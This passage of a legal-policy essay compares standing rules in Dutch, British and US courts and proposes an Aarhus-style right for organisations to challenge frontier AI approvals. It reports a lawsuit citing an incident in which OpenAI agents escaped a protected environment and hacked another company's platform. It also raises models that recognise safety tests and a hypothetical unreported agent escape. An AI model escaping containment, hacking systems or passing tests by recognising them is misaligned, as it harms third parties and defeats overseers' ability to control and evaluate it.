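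US federal courts are no more willing than British ones to order new climate or AI laws. In *Juliana v. United States* (2020), an appeals court accepted that climate change had injured some of the 21 young claimants, but held that judges could not order the government to adopt a plan to phase out fossil fuel emissions. Massachusetts won its case in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), where the Supreme Court held that the EPA could not base its refusal to regulate greenhouse gases on reasons unconnected with the Clean Air Act. But Massachusetts was a state losing its own coastline, and it could rely on an existing statute.

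For claims against the national authorities, the three systems compare as follows.

| | Netherlands | Britain | United States, federal courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation's access | It must represent the interests at stake | It must have a sufficient interest, which expertise can help to show | It must show an injury to itself or to a member |
| Unlawful decision | Judges can annul it, usually in the administrative courts | Judges can annul it | Judges can annul it if there is an injury |
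| Non-enforcement | Judges can order compliance | Judges can make the authority reconsider, but seldom order a particular step | Judges can order the authority to perform a mandatory duty |
| Legislative inaction | Judges can order the state to act without dictating the contents of a law | No order to legislate | No order to legislate |

### The San Francisco lawsuit

State courts in the United States do not have to follow the federal rule on injury. On 12 November 2026 four non-profits, Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco's Superior Court, a state court. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with an incident from July, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped from a supposedly protected environment and hacked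 another company's platform. OpenAI did not discover this until days later.

The four organisations quote the companies' leaders at length. Dario Amodei of Anthropic put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25 per cent. Anthropic also warned investors in November that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. These statements make it awkward for the companies to deny the danger, but they do not prove that developing the models is illegal.

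For that, the organisations rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices they attack:

- recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves;
- the development of artificial general intelligence or superintelligence;
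- the deployment of advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks;
- the deployment of systems that hack other people's computers;
- the deployment of systems that can escape their developers' control.

The hacking claim has the firmest basis because hacking is already illegal, though the companies may argue that they never intended it. No statute obviously forbids developing superintelligence. The organisations also argue that the companies' conduct is a public nuisance, meaning that it interferes with the whole community's health, safety or property. In California, a private person who sues directly for public nuisance must show that it is specially injurious to her, which is difficult when everyone shares the danger. The organisations may be able to avoid this requirement by using the nuisance as the basis for an unfair competition claim.

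Until 2004, anyone could bring an unfair competition claim in California for the general public, so the state had something close to an *actio popularis*. Voters abolished this in a referendum after lawyers used it to extract settlements from small businesses. A private claimant must now have suffered an injury and lost money or property. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the groups say they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the harms that the companies' models threaten.

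The US Supreme Court rejected much the same argument in the mifepristone case, but California's Supreme Court had accepted a similar one in 2023. A doctors' association had spent 200 to 250 hours of staff time responding to an insurer's policy on referrals. The California court held that this could count as a loss, provided the association was responding to a threat to its mission and not just preparing to sue. The argument probably suits Public Citizen, a consumer group with many other causes, better than the Alliance for Secure AI, whose staff would presumably be working on AI anyway.

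The organisations want the judge to stop all five companies from developing or deploying new AI models. That is a lot to ask of one trial judge, who would have to decide what counts as a new model and when it is safe enough to release. Californian courts sometimes decline unfair competition claims that would require them to do a regulator's job or settle complex economic policy, and the companies will surely ask the court to decline this one. A narrower order, such as a ban on testing agents with access to the open internet, would be easier to justify.

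Even if the organisations won on every claim, the court's order would bind only the companies. The organisations have not sued California or the federal government, so no order in this case could make either regulate AI. On 18 November, Australasian Lawyer's *Advocacy groups sue five AI companies* (2026) reported no further step in the case, and none appears to have followed by early December.

Public officials have had more effect so far. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June 2026, and in September asked a judge to stop it from developing new models without outside oversight. The judge has not ruled, but Bot Mutiny cites an OpenAI spokesperson as saying that the company paused training its most capable models after Florida's request and will not resume until it has more safeguards. An attorney general who enforces a consumer protection statute generally does not have to prove an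 injury of her own. In a separate lawsuit, other claimants allege that four AI companies illegally agreed to slow down.

### Private enforcement in American AI legislation

A statute could give organisations a firmer legal basis than unfair competition law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) compares the three main proposals in Congress, none of which is law. Rep. Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Sen. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models.

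These bills rely mainly on the regulator. Of the reported provisions, the one that would most clearly help a private claimant is in the SAFE AI Act, which would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That would suit a company whose computers an AI agent had hacked, but it would not give people a right to sue over a danger to everyone. Even if Congress added a citizen-suit clause, *Lujan* would still require plaintiffs in federal court to show an injury. The clause would be most useful against a regulator that missed a deadline or ignored a mandatory duty, provided an injured plaintiff could be found.

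Existing state laws on frontier AI leave enforcement largely to public officials. California's 2025 law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Only the attorney general can seek penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation. Employees can sue if their employer punishes them for reporting a danger, but the public has no equivalent right. New York's RAISE Act also relies on the attorney general and expressly creates no private right of action.

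California's unfair competition law, however, may provide a way around this. The state's Supreme Court has let private claimants base an unfair competition claim on the breach of a statute that gave them no right to sue. An organisation that had lost money could try the same with SB 53, for instance if a developer concealed a serious incident. It could not collect the penalties, but a judge might order the developer to report the incident.

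## Designing an equivalent right for frontier AI

Few people have proposed an Aarhus-style right over AI, and no government appears to have drafted one. Nathalie Smuha, a legal scholar at KU Leuven, made the fullest proposal in *Beyond the individual* (2021), but she wrote about discrimination, election manipulation and unaccountable officials, not catastrophes.

Smuha argues that AI can harm society in ways that go beyond the sum of the harms to individuals. A biased facial recognition system wrongs the people it misidentifies, but everyone else has an interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally. Individuals may not defend that interest in court because they don't know that a system harmed them, their own loss is too small to justify a lawsuit, or they accepted the system in exchange for a service. The first two problems also apply to frontier AI. Hardly anyone outside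 a company knows what its unreleased models can do, and few people would pay for a lawsuit over their own share of the danger.

Smuha's remedy borrows from environmental law. Before a public body bought an AI system that could affect society, it would publish an impact assessment and take comments on it. An agency would monitor AI's wider effects, as the European Environment Agency monitors the environment. Anyone could ask for information about the AI systems that public authorities use, and could go to court if an authority skipped the assessment, excluded the public or broke the law on AI. This right to go to court is wider than the one in Aarhus, which lets states set criteria for claimants. Smuha mostly has public authorities' own systems in mind, but she suggests exploring whether the same rights should cover private systems that shape public life, such as social media platforms.

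Other proposals focus on different remedies. *The Right to AI* (2025) calls for local AI councils and public audits. *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (2022) proposes an international convention under which national legal systems would hold manufacturers and operators accountable. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) comes closer to addressing standing. It advises governments to state who can invoke each recommendation in an AI policy, and to turn an agency's duties into rights where the harm warrants it. For diffuse harms, it recommends making an agency responsible. That is a sensible first step, but someone must also be able to act when the agency itself is at fault.

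The Aarhus institutions have looked at AI as a tool for public participation rather than as a risk to be challenged in court. Landmark Chambers' *Public participation and emerging technologies* describes a task force that encouraged governments to test new technologies for this purpose. A drafter would therefore have to draw most of the right from the environmental cases.

### What would replace "the environment"

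A drafter could follow Smuha and protect broad interests such as equality, democracy and the rule of law. Many organisations would support that, but the right would cover almost any dispute about AI, and judges would have few standards for reviewing a decision. Smuha warns that damage to these interests is harder to measure than damage from an oil spill.

A threshold of computing power, like the AI Act's 10²⁵ operations, is much easier to apply, but it goes out of date. Suppose better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. After two years, a developer could match the abilities of a 10²⁵-operation model with about 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations, and the law would not cover the new model.

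The third option is to define the law's scope by naming the dangers, such as help with weapons that could kill large numbers of people, attacks on essential services, and systems that evade human control. This definition should last longer, but a model has to be tested before anyone knows whether the law applies to it. It would work better combined with a measure of computing power, which would determine which models need testing, while the named dangers would determine what the law covers. Aarhus similarly combines listed and unlisted activities.

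The definition should cover training and internal use as well as release. A right limited to products on sale might not cover an incident like the escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026. The definition should also include any rule that serves to limit the named dangers, whatever statute contains it. Augustyniak (2025), in *Deutsche Umwelthilfe eV Implementing the Aarhus Convention in EU Law*, points out that the Court of Justice treated a rule on vehicle approvals as law relating to the environment. By the same reasoning, a rule on screening DNA orders could count as AI safety law if its purpose was to stop people from making a virus with a model's help.

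### Who could bring a claim

Letting everyone sue would create an *actio popularis*, which few legislatures would accept. Aarhus suggests instead a list of qualifying organisations, with a clause that deems them to have an interest. That clause is worth copying word for word, because the court relied on it to reject the German restriction in the Trianel case. Without it, an organisation would have to explain why a danger to everyone concerns it in particular.

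The conditions need more changes. An organisation should be non-profit and independent of AI developers, and its statutes should mention public safety or human rights. Instead of a minimum age, which would shut out new groups, a drafter might require proven expertise, such as published evaluations of models. University institutes could also qualify this way.

People outside such organisations could use a petition, as the Aarhus Regulation allows with 4,000 signatures. People whom an AI system has already harmed should keep their ordinary right to sue, without needing the support of an organisation or a petition.

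### Which acts and omissions

The right should cover both approvals and decisions that a model needs no approval. Otherwise, the regulator could avoid every lawsuit by exempting models. The Dutch government's agreement with the operator of the Borssele nuclear plant is a reason to also cover informal promises to a developer if they settle the matter in advance.

Non-enforcement is harder to challenge because when a regulator does nothing, there is no decision for a court to annul. The solution is to let a qualifying organisation ask the regulator to act and to require a reasoned answer within, say, 30 days. The law would treat silence as a refusal, which the organisation could then challenge. EU competition law already entitles complainants to a formal answer, but the AI Act does not.

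Organisations could also sue developers directly. This avoids arguments about the regulator's discretion, but a judge and a regulator could give a company conflicting instructions. An AI law could handle this as the American Clean Air Act does, by blocking a citizen's suit over a violation if the authorities are already diligently pursuing the polluter in court.

The Aarhus Convention excludes legislation, and most parliaments would insist that an AI version did too. A government could still accept a duty to publish a yearly assessment of whether its AI laws are adequate, with reasons for leaving any gap unfilled. If it published nothing, or ignored its own scientists, a court could order it to do the assessment properly. The British net zero case relied on a similar duty. The court could not order the government to introduce a bill, but the government would have to defend its inaction in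 public.

### A rule to enforce and a record to examine

Aarhus claimants enforce standards that other laws set, such as the habitat rules in the Trianel case. Few comparable laws cover AI, so if a country copied only the access-to-justice clause, organisations could sue but would have few standards to enforce.

A court could enforce specific conditions for approving a model more easily than a general duty to "have due regard to safety". If the regulator held a meeting about safety, recorded it, and approved the model, a court would probably find no breach of the general duty. The statute could instead prohibit approval unless independent evaluators had tested the final version for its ability to help make biological weapons and the regulator had answered in writing every serious concern its scientific advisers raised. A judge who knew nothing about AI could check both conditions.

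Smuha similarly wants AI duties to set specific standards for processes or outcomes, not just repeat that human rights must be respected. Outcome standards would be more ambitious. For example, the law could forbid any model with more than a one-in-a-million yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, much as nuclear regulators use numerical targets for accidents. But nobody can measure that chance for a frontier model, so the court would accept whichever plausible figure the regulator preferred.

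A model could pass every test that process standards require and still be dangerous, particularly if it recognised the tests. The statute should therefore also require the regulator to refuse approval when it has credible evidence of a serious danger that the developer has not dealt with. Judges would defer to the regulator more on whether that condition was met than on whether a test took place, but the regulator would at least have to address the evidence.

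Even a precise rule is hard to enforce if nobody outside the company can tell whether it has been broken. Article 5 of Aarhus requires authorities to hold and update environmental information relevant to their functions. An AI statute would have to go further and require developers to give the regulator a safety file with their test results, known failures, serious incidents and any disagreements among evaluators. Under a protocol to Aarhus adopted in Kyiv in 2003, factories already report their pollution for a public register, and developers could report incidents in the same way. Article 5 also requires authorities to immediately release any information that would help people protect themselves from an imminent threat. A similar duty would be appropriate if an AI agent were spreading through hospital computers.

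### Access to the safety file

Some of the safety file would have to stay secret. A report showing that a model can help someone make a virus might itself help that person. Model weights, the learned numbers that make a model work, are extremely valuable to thieves.

A sensible law would divide the file on a model into a public part and a restricted part. The public would see who tested which version and for what, how the model performed, what the scientific advisers said, and why the regulator approved it. The Almaty amendment takes this approach to genetically modified organisms by ruling out confidentiality for the risk assessment. The restricted part would hold the weights, security arrangements and dangerous technical details.

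The court would need some way to use the restricted part. For trade secrets, judges in competition cases often set up a confidentiality ring, in which named lawyers and experts can read the documents but may not share them with their client. An organisation's technical expert could then check whether the tests supported the approval. For national security secrets, Britain uses special advocates, security-cleared lawyers who argue for the excluded party but normally cannot discuss the secret material with that party. This makes the hearing much poorer, so the law should reserve special advocates for real security secrets and let the judge inspect whatever the government or the developer wants to withhold.

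### Intensity of review, interim orders and costs

Neither the lightest nor the heaviest standard of review suits frontier AI. If a court could intervene only when the regulator had acted irrationally, a claimant would almost never win on the evidence. Letting judges make the decision again themselves would leave them deciding how much risk a country should accept.

The EU pesticide cases suggest a better approach, in which a court would check strictly whether the regulator followed the law, used complete and accurate evidence, and responded to its own advisers. The court would defer to the regulator on how to weigh any remaining danger against a model's benefits. If the regulator relied on a safeguard, such as a filter that blocks questions about viruses, it would have to show that someone had tested whether the safeguard works.

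The judge also has to decide whether an approval stays in force during the case. A court can later order a company to withdraw a model that runs on the company's own computers, but nobody can recall weights once they have been published for download. The law could make every approval take effect only after a short standstill, with a longer one for approvals to publish weights. EU procurement law already makes public authorities wait at least ten days before signing a contract, so that losing bidders can go to court first.

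After the standstill, the claimant would need an injunction. Judges often compare the harm from granting one with the harm from refusing it, but on that test a claimant who alleges a catastrophe would win nearly every time, even with a foolish case. Suppose a month's delay costs the developer £50 million and a catastrophe would cost £100 billion. The delay is then worthwhile if it has more than a 0.05 per cent chance of preventing the catastrophe. The judge should therefore first require a serious argument that the regulator broke a specific rule. A claimant who passed that test should not have to promise to compensate the developer, since no charity could pay.

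A fixed cap on costs would protect the organisation if it lost, as it does in British environmental cases. It would not cover the organisation's own experts, who might need weeks and a good deal of computing power. The court could appoint one independent expert at public expense, which would also reduce a rich developer's advantage.

### A compliance body open to the public

An international right needs a body that can hear complaints when national courts refuse to. The Aarhus Compliance Committee is a good model for access because it charges nothing and does not require complainants to be victims, but its funding is inadequate. The European Environmental Bureau's *Aarhus Convention: the public loves it, States not so much* (2026) reports that a shortfall in voluntary contributions has left the Committee with more cases than it can handle. The treaty's special rapporteur, whose role is to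 protect environmental defenders from urgent threats, also has few resources. An AI version would need a similar rapporteur for employees who report dangers, and compulsory contributions to fund both the rapporteur and the committee.

An AI treaty should also make it harder for governments to postpone adopting the findings. It could follow the World Trade Organization (WTO), which adopts its dispute panels' rulings unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject them. It should not copy the WTO's rule on appointments, which the United States used to block new judges until the WTO's appeal body stopped working in 2019. A committee for AI would need a way to fill its seats even if one government objected.

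### Choosing the legal instrument

The most literal approach would be to amend Aarhus. According to the United Nations, an ordinary amendment takes effect for the governments that ratify it once three quarters of the parties, or 36 of today's 48, have done so. The amendment on modified organisms took almost twenty years. An amendment to an annex is much faster, taking effect after about a year for every party that has not objected, unless more than a third object. So the parties could in principle add the training or release of frontier models to the list of activities that need public participation, and the strong right in Article 9(2) would then apply.

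The shortcut would apply only where a country already requires developers to get a permit, and governments could fairly object that escaped software has little to do with a treaty on environmental matters. A protocol, a separate agreement linked to the treaty, could have a wider scope. The Kyiv protocol on pollution registers took about six years to enter into force and is open to countries outside Aarhus.

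A protocol to the Framework Convention on AI would be a better fit. In the preamble to this Council of Europe treaty, the signatories expect "further instruments" on specific issues, and the treaty's conference of governments may consider adding to it. Every party would have to accept an amendment to the main text, whereas a protocol could bind only the governments that wanted it. A protocol could also drop the exemption for systems still in development. But the treaty is not in force, and the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026) describes a conference that was still discussing Switzerland's path to ratification. A government can also leave the treaty with little more than three months' notice, so the treaty would do little to hold a government that faced an embarrassing lawsuit.

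An entirely new treaty on frontier AI could contain both the safety rules and the right to enforce them, which would solve the problem of the missing standards. It would be the hardest option to negotiate, and citizens' right to sue would be among the first things governments traded away.

A domestic statute is the quickest choice because only one parliament has to pass it, and it can settle every detail from the standstill to the costs cap. The EU could create the same kind of right by amending the AI Act so that qualifying organisations may complain to the AI Office about models and must receive a formal decision. As addressees of that decision, they could then challenge it in the General Court. There is precedent for this in the Commission's practice of putting clauses on access to justice into individual legislative proposals, which *Access to Justice in Environmental Matters in the EU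 Legal Order* describes.

### The states that would probably stay out

Most leading developers are in the United States and China. Neither country is likely to join a treaty of this kind, although ISHR's *UNECE* notes that any UN member state can join Aarhus.

American membership would also achieve less than it seems, because a treaty cannot override the Constitution. After *Lujan*, an organisation would still have to show an injury in federal court. An approval system looks feasible in the United States. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) concludes that freedom of speech probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, and that regulators should define what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. A Californian statute might do more than a treaty, because many of the developers are based in the state and its courts need not apply the federal rule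 on injury, but Congress could override the statute.

China has let established environmental organisations sue polluters since 2015, so its law already recognises a form of public-interest standing. But it leaves public-interest lawsuits against government agencies to public prosecutors, and an AI right would be used mainly against agencies.

A treaty without the United States and China could still govern what companies sell in its members' markets and how members protect their own hospitals and power grids. But it could not govern a dangerous model that a company used only inside its own laboratories in California or Hangzhou, and no clause on standing can fix that serious gap.

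### One organisation, three claims

Suppose a country requires approval before anyone releases a frontier model. Under the statute, independent evaluators must test whether the final version can help with biological weapons, and developers must report any escape by an AI agent within 72 hours. The statute also gives qualifying organisations the right to sue.

On 1 March the regulator approves a model. The public part of the file shows that the evaluators tested the 10 January version, but the developer kept training the model until 20 February. An organisation files a claim during the standstill, and the judge suspends the approval. The regulator argues that the extra training was minor. That might be true, but the statute requires testing of the "final version", so the court annuls the approval in April. The evaluators repeat the test, and the regulator may well approve the model in May.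 If the statute had required only "adequate" testing, the regulator's argument would probably have been plausible enough to win.

In September an employee reveals that some of the developer's agents escaped in July and that the company never reported it. The organisation asks the regulator to act, and the regulator replies within 30 days that it has other priorities. If the statute says the regulator "must" investigate an unreported escape, the court can order an investigation, though the regulator will still choose the penalty. If the statute says "may", the court can only check the regulator's reasons.

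The developer then opens a laboratory in a neighbouring country that has no AI law. An organisation there asks the government to pass one, and the government refuses. There is no approval to annul and nobody has broken a rule, so a right copied from Aarhus gives the organisation no claim. Whether it can succeed depends on whether the country has joined a treaty that requires its members to regulate frontier AI.

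| Design | Flawed approval | Unreported escape | No statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aarhus amendment | Survives if the country requires approval | Survives if a national rule requires reporting and counts as environmental law | Fails |
| Protocol to the Framework Convention, with a duty to regulate | Survives once national law carries out the protocol | Survives on the same condition | Survives before the compliance body, and in courts that can apply the duty directly |
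| New AI treaty with the same duty | As for the protocol, if governments keep the right to sue | As for the protocol | As for the protocol |
| Domestic statute | Survives | Survives, most clearly if the regulator "must" act | Fails, because the country has not passed one |

Even where the last claim survives, the remedy would differ from country to country. Dutch judges can apply a sufficiently precise treaty duty directly, while British judges cannot enforce a treaty that Parliament has not made part of national law. A finding by the compliance body would put pressure on either government but could not enact legislation.

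### Objections special to AI

**Secrecy.** A government might say that even a divided file is too dangerous, because a leak from a confidentiality ring could help a terrorist. That is a good reason to let only the judge see a few documents, but not to hide the date of a test or the name of the evaluator, which was all the first claim above needed. Some cases will depend entirely on secret evidence, and the organisation will have to argue them without seeing all of it.

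A lawsuit as slow as the one over Volkswagen's software would outlast several generations of frontier models. Strict deadlines and a standstill would help with approvals, as long as the courts had enough judges to meet the deadlines. Organisations could also challenge something that lasts longer than a model, such as the regulator's testing policy. A ruling that the policy is unlawful would apply to the next model as well, whereas a ruling on one old model may have little practical effect.

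**Judges' competence.** Few judges could assess whether a model is likely to deceive its developers. A precise statute would not require them to, just as the judges in the Belgian nuclear case did not have to know how to design a reactor. Their lack of technical expertise would be a much bigger problem under a vague duty of safety, which is one more reason not to rely on one.

**Industry-funded and hostile claimants.** A developer could pay a friendly organisation to delay a rival's model, or to bring a deliberately weak case and lose, in the hope of setting a helpful precedent. Organisations should therefore have to disclose their large donors, and others should be able to join a case they think the claimant is mishandling. A strict ban on money connected with the industry would go too far, since some philanthropists who fund AI safety work have also invested in AI companies. A claimant's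 motives matter less if the claim is sound, because the public benefits when a skipped safety test is exposed, even by a rival.

A company that disliked the law could train its models elsewhere. The law can limit the benefit of moving by applying to anyone who sells in the country, as the AI Act does in the EU. That works for a market as large as the EU, but a developer might stop offering its best model in a small country. Most of the cost to companies would come from the safety rules rather than the right to enforce them, although companies also dislike the uncertainty of lawsuits. A small country would do better to adopt such a right together with its neighbours.
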